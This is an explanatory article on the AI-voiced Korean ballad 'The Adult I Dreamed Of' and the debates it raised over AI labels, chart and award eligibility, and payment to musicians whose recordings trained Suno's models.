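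The 97% figure comes from only three songs, and a different three might give a very different result, so it does not measure how often people mistake AI music for human music in general. Deezer also tags AI music and has an interest in showing that people need the tags. Still, the result is far from what one would expect if listeners could reliably hear the difference.

Listeners can also miss AI music outside a test. Wikitree reports that a Mashable journalist liked a funk song in their Spotify queue and learned it was AI-made only after researching the artist. Meomuru's song should be at least as hard to recognize as AI-made as the songs in the Ipsos test, because Lee and Choi corrected the unnatural Korean pronunciation that might have revealed that the singer was AI.

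### Whether listeners want to know

The most often cited Korean figure is that 85.6% of people think AI labels are necessary. 송 traces it to a survey by the research company Opensurvey, which asked 3,000 men and women nationwide and 900 social media users about guidelines for labelling AI content. Of all respondents, 54.1% chose "absolutely necessary" and another 31.5% agreed less strongly.

The survey was about AI content in general, not music. Some respondents may have had faked news photographs or fraudulent videos in mind, which do far more obvious harm than a ballad, and they may not feel as strongly about labeling songs. That is a bigger doubt than random error, which would be only a percentage point or two with a sample that large.

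The Deezer and Ipsos survey is more useful here because it was about music. 80% of respondents wanted labels on fully AI-generated songs, and 45% of streaming users wanted to be able to filter AI music out. The two percentages may come from different groups, but if they are roughly comparable, about a third of people want a label without wanting to avoid the music.

Neither survey shows how people feel about songs made partly with AI, because Ipsos asked about fully AI-generated music and Opensurvey asked about all AI content. According to 송, some Korean listeners see little problem with Meomuru because people were responsible for the words and the direction, others are uncomfortable with any AI-made music, and a third group mainly wants clearer labelling. Nobody has published figures on the size of these groups.

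A petition on the National Assembly's website also demands mandatory labels, as part of a wider campaign against AI music described in IBTimes UK's *South Korea Petition Demands Ban on AI Music From Charts*. The petition shows that some people care a great deal about the issue, though people who sign petitions are rarely typical of the public.

Surveys like these tend to overstate demand, because respondents give up nothing by supporting a label. Still, if even a third of Melon's users wanted to know who was singing, that would be a good reason to tell them, since adding a line of text to the player would cost the streaming service very little.

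### Whether a label changes what people play

There is much less evidence about what listeners do when they see a label. The closest thing to a Korean test is Meomuru, which reached No. 1 on Melon after newspapers had reported that the voice came from Suno, and which was still No. 1 on 30 November.

Wide publicity about AI did not make the song fail, but an unknown song labeled from its first day might do much worse. News coverage attracts some listeners and puts others off, while a small label only puts people off. Many people who played the song probably never read the news about it, and others already liked it by the time they did.

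Melon could cheaply test whether a label changes how people listen. It could show "Vocals: Suno" to a random half of its users for a month and compare how often each half finished the song, replayed it or added it to a playlist. The test should include new AI-assisted songs as well as the hit, since people have already made up their minds about the hit. Deezer and TIDAL could also publish what share of their users switch AI music off. That share will probably be lower than the 45% who told Ipsos they wanted a filter, because most people rarely change their settings.

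### Stigma

Glorywave wants people to judge songs by how they were made, and a label that says only "AI" makes that harder. A song that two songwriters spent a week on would get the same label as one that someone made by typing a sentence. If people skip every song with that label, the carefully made ones will lose listeners too.

A label can only drive listeners away if they care whether a song uses AI, so the objection that labels would reduce plays partly supports labeling. Anyone who opposes labels for that reason is asking for listeners to stay uninformed about something that would change their choice. Opponents would have to argue that listeners would misunderstand the label, for instance by assuming that AI wrote the lyrics too. That is a real risk with a bare "AI" tag, but a much smaller one with a label that identifies the voice as AI-generated and credits people with the lyrics.

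Finding out late that a song uses AI can also do damage. A label from the start might have lost Meomuru some listeners, but it would have spared others the sense of betrayal that OhmyNews describes.

The stigma objection is stronger where a label brings a penalty. YouTube's label doesn't stop a song from earning money, but TIDAL pays no royalties on recordings it labels as fully AI-generated, and Spotify by default excludes artists with its persona badge from recommendations. Musicians on TIDAL and Spotify have a financial reason to avoid the label, much as songwriters have a reason to hide AI use from KOMCA. If Melon wants honest declarations, it shouldn't base decisions about money or promotion on its label.

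### Relying on the makers' word

Apple's planned label and the record industry's proposal both rely on whoever supplies the music to declare AI use. Comparing them to the "Explicit" tag makes them seem easier to check than they are, because anyone can hear swearing and report a song that lacks the tag, but hardly anyone in the Ipsos test could hear which songs were AI-generated. Detection tools help with songs generated in one click, but Lee Si-ha told Korea JoongAng Daily that they cannot measure how much of a mixed song is human and how much is AI.

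Incomplete labels can also mislead, since listeners may assume that every unlabelled song has a human singer. How much this matters depends on how many makers are honest. Take an invented catalogue of 1,000 songs, 200 of them with AI vocals:

| Makers who declare AI vocals | Songs with a label | Unlabelled songs that have AI vocals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| One in ten | 20 | 180 of 980 (18%) |
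| Half | 100 | 100 of 900 (11%) |
| Nine in ten | 180 | 20 of 820 (2%) |

A missing label is fairly good evidence of a human singer if nine in ten makers who use AI disclose it, but almost no evidence if only one in ten does. KOMCA's experience suggests that few do, but a songwriter who declares AI to KOMCA loses all royalties on the song. Makers should answer more truthfully if the label carries no penalty, especially if Melon could remove songs whose makers lied.

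Self-declaration would have been enough for "The Adult I Dreamed Of". Its makers volunteered in June that they had used AI, and Melon only had to move that information from the album description to the player.

### Ordinary tools that contain AI

Nearly half of the KOMCA members who answered its survey had used AI when making music. A label that covered every use, from suggesting a chord to cleaning up a noisy recording, could appear on so many songs that listeners would stop noticing it.

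YouTube deals with this by counting only generative AI, not pitch correction. The record industry's "AI-generated" label covers only key elements of a recording. Both approaches seem sensible, because a listener who wants to know whether a person is singing probably doesn't care which program removed the hiss. The AI demo voices that composers sometimes leave underneath a real singer's recording are a harder case. The industry's proposal would presumably call such a song AI-assisted if the real singer carried the lead.

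The same proposal leaves out lyrics, at least at first. If a chatbot had written the words of "The Adult I Dreamed Of" and a human singer had recorded them with a human band, the song would need no label. Yet listeners moved by the words might reasonably want to know who wrote them, as well as who sang them.

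## The case for keeping AI songs out of the main charts and prizes

Many Korean performers and fans object to "The Adult I Dreamed Of" competing with human singers for first place, which an AI label would not prevent. Their complaint became much louder on Sunday 29 November, when the song won *Inkigayo*, a weekly show on the broadcaster SBS where K-pop acts perform their latest releases. Meomuru beat the girl group ILLIT and the boy band Tomorrow X Together (TXT) in the three-song contest that ends each episode, and became the first AI-assisted winner of a Korean television music show.

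Music show winners usually give a speech and perform an encore. When an AI-voiced song won, the hosts offered a few words of congratulation and the programme ended, according to The Korea Times' *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate* (2026).

### How the song won without votes or album sales

*Inkigayo* awards up to 10,000 points in six categories. The table shows each category's weight and the scores that several newspapers published for the winner and third-placed TXT.

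| Category | Maximum | Meomuru | TXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online music (50%) | 5,000 | 4,883 | 1,041 |
| Social media (20%) | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Album sales (10%) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Broadcast airplay (10%) | 1,000 | 113 | 0 |
| Viewers' advance vote (5%) | 500 | 1 | 179 |
| Live vote (5%) | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,997 | 4,720 |

TXT's 179 points in the advance vote are its total minus its points in the other categories. ILLIT came second with 4,834 points. The Segye Ilbo reports that 3,755 of those came from online music, which leaves 1,079 from everything else.

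Meomuru's online score of 4,883 was higher than either rival's total, so it would have won on that score alone. TXT earned the maximum for social media, albums and the live vote, but those three categories add up to only 3,500 points. A heavily streamed song can therefore win without any votes, even against a song with full points in the other three categories.

The result was still close. If SBS had given online music 48% of the score instead of 50%, and spread the difference proportionally over the other categories, TXT would have won by 4,826 points to 4,806. If SBS had left Meomuru out, ILLIT would have won.

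The airplay score could also have changed the winner. 백 (2026) points out in *AI 음원 '인기가요' 1위, 투바투는 방송점수 0점…김재중도 일침한 K팝 쇼크*, an article in the daily Sports Chosun, that radio programmes had played TXT's "Angel Bite", yet the group got no points for airplay. Another 278 points would have put TXT first. SBS may have counted a different week or different programmes, but any mistake it made would have had nothing to do with AI.

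### What the performers object to

The singer Kim Jae-joong, a former member of TVXQ! and co-founder of a talent agency, asked on X the same evening whether he was alone in feeling sorry for the artists who had sweated over their work. He called the singers on stage the day's real No. 1. He also asked whether a humanoid robot that made a great discovery should get a Nobel Prize, and whether people should elect an AI president if it had better political judgement than a human. He argued that acknowledging what AI achieves is different from giving it the same rights and status as people.

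The project that won on *Inkigayo* belongs to two human songwriters, and the win gave no rights to an AI. Kim Jae-joong's distinction is more useful when applied to the prize. A broadcaster can acknowledge that millions of people like a recording without agreeing that it should win an award meant for performers.

Kevin of the group The Boyz was harsher, saying that the win was no different from stealing the time and tears that singers had put into their work, according to OhmyNews. TXT's members said on a livestream that all the nominated singers must have prepared intensely. Beomgyu, a member of TXT, added the single word "click", apparently a jab at how easily people can make songs with AI.

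The word "click" is unfair to Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk, who wrote the lyrics and spent about a week on the production. It describes the singing better, because nobody trained for years to sing this ballad, recorded it repeatedly or risked cracking a note on live television.

Fans make much the same argument. Guzman Gonzalez reports in TenAsia that they think it unfair for artists with long training and punishing schedules to compete for the same award as a project with no singer. Some want a separate chart for AI music or conditions for entering the main one.

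백 adds an economic argument. Agencies spend enormous amounts on training and promoting idol groups, whose members can fall ill, get into trouble or decline to renew their contracts. Meomuru avoids nearly all of these costs and risks. 백 cites a YouTube channel's estimate that the song had earned around 200 million won, and calls such projects a devil's temptation for small agencies short of money. They may well be, but excluding the song from *Inkigayo* would do little to reduce the temptation, because the money comes mostly from streaming, which would continue.

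### Virtual singers and the purpose of a music show

An act with no visible human singer had already won a music show on one of Korea's main networks in March 2024, when PLAVE, a group whose real members perform as animated characters, won MBC's *Show! Music Core*. TenAsia's *플레이브도 AI 음원도 '음방 1위'* (2026) compares that win with the AI song's. PLAVE's members thanked their fans in a prepared video, and the fans congratulated one another on the streaming and voting they had done. The members also help write their songs and choreography, and they joke with one another on livestreams, so fans were following people as well as listening to music.

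These fans see first place as something they and the artist achieve together. *Inkigayo*'s scoring encourages that view, because fans can raise an act's score by buying albums and voting. Meomuru's victory feels wrong to them because hardly anyone had tried to help the song win.

### Effort and popularity

The objection is that performers' effort deserves a prize and that a chart gives a false picture if it includes AI songs. These two claims need different evidence.

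The second claim is weak for this song. Melon's chart measures listening, and by all accounts a great many people listened. The singer's effort doesn't affect whether the count is right. A chart without the song would usefully show which recordings by human singers were most popular, but it would no longer show what Koreans played most.

Fake plays, or plays that nobody heard, would be a good reason to exclude a song from a chart. The multi-platform Circle Chart decided to drop muted streams because it did not regard them as real listening. Herald Business's *써클차트, 음소거 스트리밍 차트 집계 반영 안 한다* reports that they made up at least about 7% of streaming in Korea in an average week. Dropping them made the chart a better record of what people heard. Removing Meomuru's plays would have the opposite effect unless someone showed that they were fake, and none of the song's critics quoted here has suggested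 that.

The claim about effort is stronger for prizes, because whoever gives a prize can choose what it rewards. But effort alone is a poor criterion. *Inkigayo* has never scored training or rehearsal, and few people would want a dull song to win because the group had practised longer. Performance is a better criterion, because the show exists to put singers on a stage. A rule that a person must have sung the winning song would fit that purpose, and nobody would have to measure effort.

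백 asks why singers should not have the same protection as actors, since nobody gives a best-actor award to an AI character, however popular the drama is. The comparison is good, but it would still let the drama's writers win a prize for the script.

### The case for counting the song

*Inkigayo*'s producers answered the critics on 1 December. They said the show counts songs officially released on Korean music platforms and that they cannot arbitrarily exclude one (김, 2026, *'인기가요' 1위 휩쓴 AI 음원 후폭풍…"특정 곡 제외 불가"*). They added that the song had also topped the country's biggest chart, and said they would keep thinking about reasonable criteria that respect artists' creative work.

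This is a good defence of the result on 29 November, because changing the rules after seeing who was about to win would have been unfair to Lee and Choi, who had broken none. It gives little reason to keep the current rules, though, since SBS could announce a general condition in advance and apply it to everybody.

The critic Kim Heon-sik told OhmyNews that whether the song used AI is secondary. He thinks its success exposed emotional needs that neither idol pop nor trot, an older style of Korean popular song, was meeting, and that the industry should reflect on this. He said that a number-one song without a person seems awkward now, but that people will gradually get used to it. He was less sure that audiences would accept every attempt to replace singers or dancers with AI.

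Some listeners quoted by The Korea Times are tired of English lyrics written for overseas markets and songs built around short dance challenges, and they note that machines already correct idols' voices. The last point is weak, since pitch correction changes something a person sang, while Suno supplied the whole vocal.

The *Inkigayo* scores partly support Kim Heon-sik. TXT had full marks in three categories that depend heavily on devoted fans, but only about a fifth of Meomuru's online points. ILLIT's online score of 3,755 counts against his argument, though, because it means many people were listening to idol pop too. One week of scores also cannot show whether listeners would have preferred the same ballad from a human singer. If they would have, they chose the song despite the voice, and a rule about voices would not contradict their taste.

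Another critic, Ha Jae-geun, took a middle position. He told OhmyNews that chart compilers now have to study how far AI-assisted songs should compete on equal terms, and how to classify them.

### Australia's rule

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) has the most detailed rule. Clause 7.9 of its ARIA Charts Code of Practice (2026) allows it to exclude recordings that "are not substantially human created", including those where AI generates all or the primary portion of the creative elements. ARIA can also exclude recordings that break AI labelling standards or copyright law.

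ARIA uses the record industry's labelling definitions to tell AI-generated recordings from AI-assisted ones, according to its announcement of 25 August 2026. ARIA had explained in July that people perform the lead vocal and the primary instruments in an AI-assisted recording. The definitions do not cover lyrics or composition.

"The Adult I Dreamed Of" would be excluded because Suno generated its lead vocal, even if Lee and Choi proved that they had written every word and note. Their November single would be excluded for the same reason, despite its human guitarist, bassist and backing singers.

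An Australian case confirms this reading. The producer Josh Fawaz released a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" that spent 16 weeks on ARIA's chart of Australian singles and peaked at No. 2. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*, Fawaz later disclosed that AI had generated the vocals and drums, and ARIA said the track did not meet the new requirements. People wrote the song in the 1980s, long before Suno, but its human authorship was not enough to meet them.

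ARIA says its charts are meant to report accurately what music Australians consume, which is hard to reconcile with excluding a recording they did consume. Its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, instead justified the rule by saying that a chart that rewards unlicensed AI output would undercut the recorded music ARIA represents. That is a reason for a trade body not to celebrate a competitor's product, but excluding that product does not make the chart more accurate.

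### Sweden and the international record industry

A Swedish case is even closer to Meomuru's. "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), by an act called Jacub, reached No. 1 on Spotify's Swedish Top 50. Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts* reports that the record industry body IFPI Sweden kept it off the country's official chart. Its chief executive, Ludvig Werner, said that a "mainly AI-generated" song has no right to be on the list.

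Jacub's publisher acknowledged using AI for the voice and parts of the music, according to RouteNote's *Sweden disqualifies partly AI-generated folk-pop song from official charts despite Spotify success*. MusicRadar's *It does not have the right to be on the top list* adds that the makers argued that human songwriters and producers were mainly responsible for the song, but it was still disqualified from Sweden's official charts.

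Werner's rule gives no percentage, so a borderline song could be hard to judge. Meomuru's case would probably not be borderline, because Suno supplied the voice, the arrangement and the first version of the melody, which is at least as much as AI seems to have done for Jacub. Lee and Choi would have the best chance if they could show that they had rewritten most of the music, but the AI voice might still be enough to exclude the song.

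The Swedish and Australian rules are now part of a wider movement. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) reports that on 29 July 2026 the three major record companies and several others proposed that charts admit AI-assisted tracks only if they are labelled and were made with legitimate AI tools. A day later IFPI issued principles for its network of official charts. The Korea Herald's *AI-assisted music now eligible for copyright registration in South Korea* lists their three conditions: an authorized AI service, a substantially human-made recording and no concerns about manipulation.

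Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* names HYBE, the parent company of the labels behind TXT and ILLIT, as a signatory. HYBE had therefore asked for a rule that would have removed Meomuru four months before the song beat those two groups. It was not reacting to a defeat, but it does gain when charts exclude cheap competitors.

Whether Suno counts as an authorized service is a separate dispute. Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts* notes that ARIA applies an authorized-service test to the ARIA Awards but, for now, not to its charts.

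### Billboard

Billboard, which compiles the main American charts, lets AI songs in if enough people listen to them. Music Business Worldwide reports that on 25 August, the day ARIA announced its ban, Billboard committed to identifying which songs on its charts use AI. "The Adult I Dreamed Of" would qualify with enough American listeners, and readers of the chart would learn that it uses AI.

This keeps the chart accurate and still shows people what they are looking at. It does not protect a singer who loses first place to a song with a generated voice, but a popularity chart may not be the right place for that protection.

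### The Grammys

The Grammys judge the writing and the performance separately. Under the Recording Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), only people can win, and a work with no human authorship cannot compete. A work that contains AI material can compete if the human contribution is meaningful and relevant to the category. That contribution must be to "the music and/or lyrics" for a songwriting award and to the performance for a performance award.

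Because of the words "and/or", Lee and Choi's lyrics should be enough for a songwriting category, however little of Suno's melody they changed. They could be nominated, but only for the parts of the song they made themselves.

Performance categories would almost certainly be closed to them because Suno supplied the performance. That includes the new award for Best Asian Pop Music Performance, which would otherwise seem the natural category for a Korean ballad.

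The song came out within this year's eligibility period of 31 August 2025 to 28 August 2026. It would also have needed general release in the United States. It is now too late to enter it, because entries closed on 21 August, before the song became a hit.

| Chart or prize | Fact that decides | Result for the song |
|---|---|---|
| *Inkigayo* | Official release on Korean platforms | Eligible |
| Billboard charts | Enough listeners in the United States | Eligible, with its AI use identified |
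| ARIA charts | AI lead vocal | Excluded |
| Swedish official chart | AI voice and a large AI share of the music | Almost certainly excluded |
| Grammy for songwriting | Human lyrics | Eligible in principle, but entries have closed |
| Grammy for performance | No human performance | Excluded |

A new recording could reverse some of these results. HK01's *AI歌手首奪人氣歌謠冠軍* (2026) mentions that the actor Gong Yoo recently sang the ballad at a fan meeting. If a human singer and band released a version, ARIA would probably accept it even if the tune were exactly as Suno first wrote it, because the definitions it applies concern the recording. ARIA's rule therefore protects performers much better than composers.

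### Korea's charts and awards

Circle Chart had no published rule against AI songs by early December, and it counted this one, which led seven of its categories. 경향신문's *상반기 스트리밍 1위, 한로로 ‘사랑하게 될 거야’…앨범은 BTS ‘아리랑’* confirms that the Korea Popmusic Industry Association runs the chart. The three principles for AI music that the association published on 24 November set no condition for entering the chart, but the detailed policy it has promised by the end of the year could set one.

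The association will have to reconcile two ways of sorting songs. According to 우, in *가온차트, 써클차트로 개편…글로벌 K팝 차트 첫 1위=BTS 제이홉*, Circle Chart's operator joined IFPI as its Korean national group in 2022. IFPI's approach, as ARIA applies it, would remove Meomuru because of the voice, but the association's own outline would probably treat the song as AI-assisted, which suggests it could stay.

Circle Chart's choice could have effects well beyond its own chart, because it supplies data to television music shows and year-end awards. If it stopped reporting figures for songs with AI vocals, some of those shows and awards might drop those songs without adopting rules of their own.

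Two of the main Korean awards left Meomuru off their lists this year, but probably not because of AI. The song was eligible by date for the Melon Music Awards, which covered music released between 20 November 2025 and 14 October 2026. Soompi's *Melon Music Awards 2026 Announces Nominees For Category Awards + TOP10 Winners* (2026) does not list it among the nominees for Song of the Year. Digital performance makes up 60% of the score for that award, and a panel and a public vote make up 20% each. Meomuru's rivals had been collecting plays for months, while it had only just reached Melon's top three when the eligibility period ended and did not reach No. 1 until the day before the ceremony began.

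The Golden Disc Awards chose from music released between early November 2025 and late October 2026, using figures such as digital consumption and album sales. *BTS, aespa, IVE and Cortis nominated in both main categories* (Cho, 2026) lists 20 digital nominees, including PLAVE but not Meomuru. Neither set of published criteria mentions AI. The organizers may have privately excluded the song, but its late rise is enough to explain its absence. Next year's awards will not be a better test, because a song released in June 2026 will normally be too old to enter.

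### A separate chart

Many fans want AI songs to compete only with one another. Listeners could then still find out which AI songs were popular, and human singers would get their first places back. HIT!Magazine's *Petição na Coreia do Sul pede proibição de músicas feitas por IA* describes a Korean petition to go further and ban AI songs from charts and awards.

Someone would have to decide which songs belong on the AI chart. Counting any use of AI would be as sweeping as KOMCA's 0% rule. If only fully AI-generated songs counted, Meomuru would stay on the main chart, which would not resolve the fans' complaint. ARIA's test, based on who performed the lead vocal and the main instruments, is the most workable of these because its criteria are specific.

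Excluding AI songs makes honest disclosure harder to get, as labels that carry a penalty do. ARIA judged Fawaz's track using information the artist provided, and other producers may provide less.

Melon would do better to add a chart of human singers than to remove AI songs from the Top 100. The Top 100 could keep showing what people play, and the second chart could leave out recordings with an AI-generated lead vocal. A mistake in the second chart would matter less, because anyone could check the full count. The drawback is that newspapers would probably keep treating the Top 100 as the main chart, and Meomuru would still have been No. 1 on it.

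*Inkigayo* gives only one trophy a week, so it must either keep its present rule and accept more wins like this one or require that a person sang the lead vocal. That requirement would exclude Meomuru and admit PLAVE, which seems close to what the objectors want. SBS could easily check most entries by asking the singer to come to the studio and sing, an option a streaming chart doesn't have.

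## The case for paying musicians whose work trained the AI

Some Korean listeners quoted by HK01 wanted "The Adult I Dreamed Of" off the charts because the AI behind it had learned from human music. Many musicians conclude from the same fact that they should be paid. Suno can produce a rock ballad only because the company copied a vast number of recordings and trained a model on them. The owners of those recordings, and of the compositions in them, argue that Suno needed their consent and owes them money. This claim doesn't depend on who owns the parts of Meomuru's song or whether KOMCA registers it.

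Suno told an American court that building its service required "tens of millions of instances" of recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. In September 2026, Suno admitted using a downloading program to take training audio from YouTube. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of a German case, Suno then linked each audio file to its title, genre and lyrics, converted these bundles into tokens (small units that a model can process) and trained the model on them.

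Meomuru's song came out on 23 June, eleven weeks before Suno launched a model that it says it trained on licensed music, so Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk must have used an older model. That model's training data presumably included Korean recordings, since it could hardly have learned to sing in Korean without them, but nobody has published a list of the data.

### Copying in training and copying in the song

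Suppose Suno's training files included a Korean ballad from the 1990s. Its composer could bring a claim against Lee and Choi if Meomuru's chorus repeats the ballad's, but not if it only has the sound of the period, because copyright does not protect a style. Even then, Suno would still have copied the ballad to train its model, and the composer might have a claim against the company for that.

No musician or publisher appears to have publicly accused Meomuru of copying a particular work. This is mildly reassuring because many people who know Korean ballads well have heard the song, though a resemblance to an obscure foreign album track could have gone unnoticed. For now, the case for paying other musicians for this song rests entirely on the use of their work to train the AI.

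The usual objection to paying these musicians is that human songwriters also learn from other people's music. Lee and Choi must have absorbed hundreds of ballads before they wrote their own, and they owe those composers nothing for the influence. This is a good argument against charging for whatever Suno's model learned about ballads in general, but it doesn't excuse how Suno got the music. Suno broke YouTube's copy protection, downloaded the files and kept backups, which someone learning from a song on the site does not normally do.

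### The Munich judgment

GEMA, the German collecting society, sued Suno in January 2025. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* names the six works in the case: "Forever Young", "Big in Japan", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Atemlos" and "Mambo No. 5". The dispute concerned their music, not their lyrics or the original recordings.

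GEMA tested two older versions of Suno, v3.5 and v4. For each song, it entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, without describing the melody, harmony or rhythm. It ran the same prompt between four and 176 times, depending on the song, and gave the court the closest matches. The judges listened to the tracks at the hearing and recognized the originals in Suno's versions. They then considered three kinds of copying.

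| Copying | Law | Court's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Using the six works for training in the United States | American | Suno infringed copyright |
| Keeping the works inside models stored on German servers | German | Suno infringed copyright |
| Giving users tracks that recognizably contain the works | German | Suno infringed copyright, and its users were not to blame |

The second finding depends on memorization. A model contains a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, rather than a folder of songs. The court held that those numbers contain a copy of a work if someone can use the model to reproduce it.

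Suno argued that its models hold only mathematical patterns and that GEMA's prompts produced the similarities. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the judges thought the matches too long and complex to be chance. They seem right. The lyrics of "Rasputin" don't specify the melody, so the tune must have come from the model.

GEMA's method shows much less about how often this happens in ordinary use, because few people enter the complete lyrics of a famous song and try 176 times. The court rejected one of GEMA's claims for a similar reason. According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), the court was not convinced that the public could get the songs at will if some took so many attempts.

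Lee and Choi also entered lyrics they had just written, whereas GEMA's prompts contained lyrics that Suno had linked to a particular recording during training. No earlier recording used the duo's lyrics, so Suno was less likely to copy one, though it could still have reproduced a tune it had memorized.

The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works without permission, and the order extends to training in the United States. Suno must also disclose how it has used the works since 1 July 2023 and pay damages, which the court has yet to set. Music Business Worldwide reports that the judgment was still open to appeal in August and that Suno has said it will appeal.

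GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, concluded that AI companies must pay for licences. The judgment supports that conclusion more narrowly than it might seem to. German law's text-and-data-mining exemption lets people copy works to analyse them by computer, provided they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. Morrison Foerster explains that the judges thought this exemption could cover preparing training files, but not a model that memorizes the works. They also held that Suno had no lawful access, because it got round YouTube's copy protection.

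A company that obtained its files lawfully, respected opt-outs and built a model that never reproduced a song might therefore owe German songwriters nothing. Other courts have ruled more favorably for AI companies. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that a Hamburg appeals court accepted that the exemptions can cover creating a training dataset. The English High Court found no memorization in an image model made by Stability AI.

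### Suno's defence in the United States

Universal Music and Sony Music are still suing Suno in Massachusetts over its older models. Suno's main defence is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on the market. The Munich judges applied the same four factors to the training and decided all of them against Suno, mainly because its output could closely resemble the originals. The Massachusetts court need not follow them and was still considering fair use at the end of October.

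The original case concerned 560 recordings, for which Suno could owe $84 million at the legal maximum of $150,000 each for wilful infringement. In May the labels asked to add 61,026 more, which would have raised that theoretical maximum above $9 billion. They now have a second lawsuit over more than 60,000 recordings, which Suno wants the court to pause until the fair-use ruling, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Losing could cost Suno far more than a licence would have, which gives it a good reason to settle with other owners, including Korean ones.

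### What Suno has licensed

Warner Music settled its own lawsuit against Suno in November 2025 and became a partner. The music company BMG and the distributor Believe followed in August and September 2026. Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September and retired the older ones.

Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says the company trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data, without any data from Universal or Sony. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) identifies the licensed music as Warner's. Suno was still adding BMG's and Believe's catalogues at launch. The company told Music Business Worldwide that "user data" means records of which of two generated versions people preferred, not audio they uploaded.

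Universal and Sony dispute that v6 makes a clean start. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that their second lawsuit accuses Suno of training v6 indirectly on unlicensed music, through the output of its older models. Even on Suno's account, v6 draws on what the company learned about users' preferences from the older models, which attracted users because Suno had trained them on other people's recordings. The advantage this gave v6 would be hard to price.

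The licences do little for the musicians whose work trained the AI behind Meomuru's hit, because the duo made the song before v6 existed. But Lee and Choi made the November single in about a month, after Suno had retired its older models, so they probably used v6. If so, some of the owners whose recordings shaped that song had agreed to the training and receive a share of Suno's revenue.

But the owner of a recording is often a record company, not the person who played or sang. Brody says Suno's partners decide how to distribute the money. Warner's chief executive has promised that its artists and songwriters will share in it, but neither side has published the terms. In June the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over money from AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). A session guitarist who played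 on thousands of licensed recordings could still have to fight for payment.

The payments may also disappoint musicians. Suno was taking in about $300 million a year in February. If it paid out 10% of that and divided the money equally among 30 million recordings (both invented figures), each recording would earn about $1 a year. A company with a million recordings would get about $1 million a year, while a songwriter with fifty would get about $50.

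### What Korean rights holders want

KOMCA announced on 30 November that it was negotiating a licence with Suno and would consider suing if they could not agree on payment for training, SBS reports. Lee Si-ha told Korea JoongAng Daily the next day that Suno's position had shifted slightly since the Munich ruling. He also wants Korean law to require AI companies to pay for training, which would make the negotiations much easier.

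KOMCA denies that fair use covers either the training or the output. TenAsia reports that KOMCA plans to set fees based on the type of AI service and the stage at which the service uses music. It will also ask AI companies to disclose which works they trained on, and it intends to take civil and criminal action where it confirms infringement.

Disclosure may matter most, because KOMCA cannot easily repeat GEMA's experiment. Suno has withdrawn the older models, and testing v6 would show little about what those models had memorized. Unless KOMCA or its members saved suitable output before September, it will need other evidence. The American labels found their recordings by searching Suno's training data with audio-recognition software.

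KOMCA also has to consider how songwriters and record companies would divide any payment. Songwriters get 10.5 won of every 65 won that Korean streaming services pay out, or about 16%. In June, American music publishers announced a deal with Suno's rival Udio that values songs and recordings equally for AI training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* (2026). Equal treatment would roughly triple the songwriters' share. A company learning to generate melodies gets much of what it needs from the composition, so KOMCA has a reasonable argument for a larger share than songwriters get from streaming.

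Record companies agree with KOMCA that AI companies should ask permission before using music. Of the 20 companies in the Korea Popmusic Industry Association's September survey, 14 replied. None supported an unconditional exemption for text and data mining, and none was keen to join a system in which AI companies use music first and pay later. The association's first principle now requires prior permission and an agreed payment for commercial AI training. Its other principles include protecting artists' faces and voices and distributing income fairly, Ji Dong-hyun reports in the daily Sports World.

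The survey covered only fourteen companies, but they and their labels accounted for 83.4% of sales among Korea's top 100 albums in 2025. Their unanimity is unsurprising, since an exemption would let outsiders use their catalogues without paying. A company could oppose an *unconditional* exemption and still accept one with payment or a right to opt out. The survey asked about training by outside AI companies, so it doesn't show that record companies object to training models on their own artists' work.

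### The case for a training exemption

AI companies reply that they could not realistically ask permission first for much of the data they need. At a government meeting in January, they warned that requiring consent for every work could keep small companies and start-ups out of the market. They added that the 260,000 graphics processors planned for Korea would be of little use if nobody knew which data was legal to use, according to ZDNet Korea. Infringement can also bring up to five years in prison, and many companies fear this more than the cost of royalties, according to a later ZDNet Korea report.

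This argument is convincing for millions of old forum posts whose authors nobody can trace, but much less so for songs, because collecting societies license music so that users don't have to negotiate with every songwriter. A company that wants to use Korean compositions can start with one such society, KOMCA.

Suno's v6 is further evidence that licensing is practical. Brody calls it the company's best model yet, even though it doesn't use Universal's or Sony's recordings. A start-up might struggle to do the same without Suno's money and years of data on user preferences. GEMA offers AI companies a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files, but that is less than 1% of what Suno used for its older models. Start-ups may have a fair complaint about the price and supply of licensed music, but cheaper licences could address it without removing the owners' right to refuse.

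The Korean government has mostly accepted that music is different. Its National AI Strategy Committee set off a backlash in December 2025 when it proposed letting AI developers use works first and pay later. *South Korea AI copyright plan sparks creator backlash* (Salivio, 2026) quotes the plan's Point 32, which calls for "explicit exceptions under the Copyright Act" for collecting and analysing data on the web. But at the January meeting the committee told KOMCA and other groups that "use first, pay later" would not apply to music, books, news or other works with an established market. AI companies would have to license those as normal.

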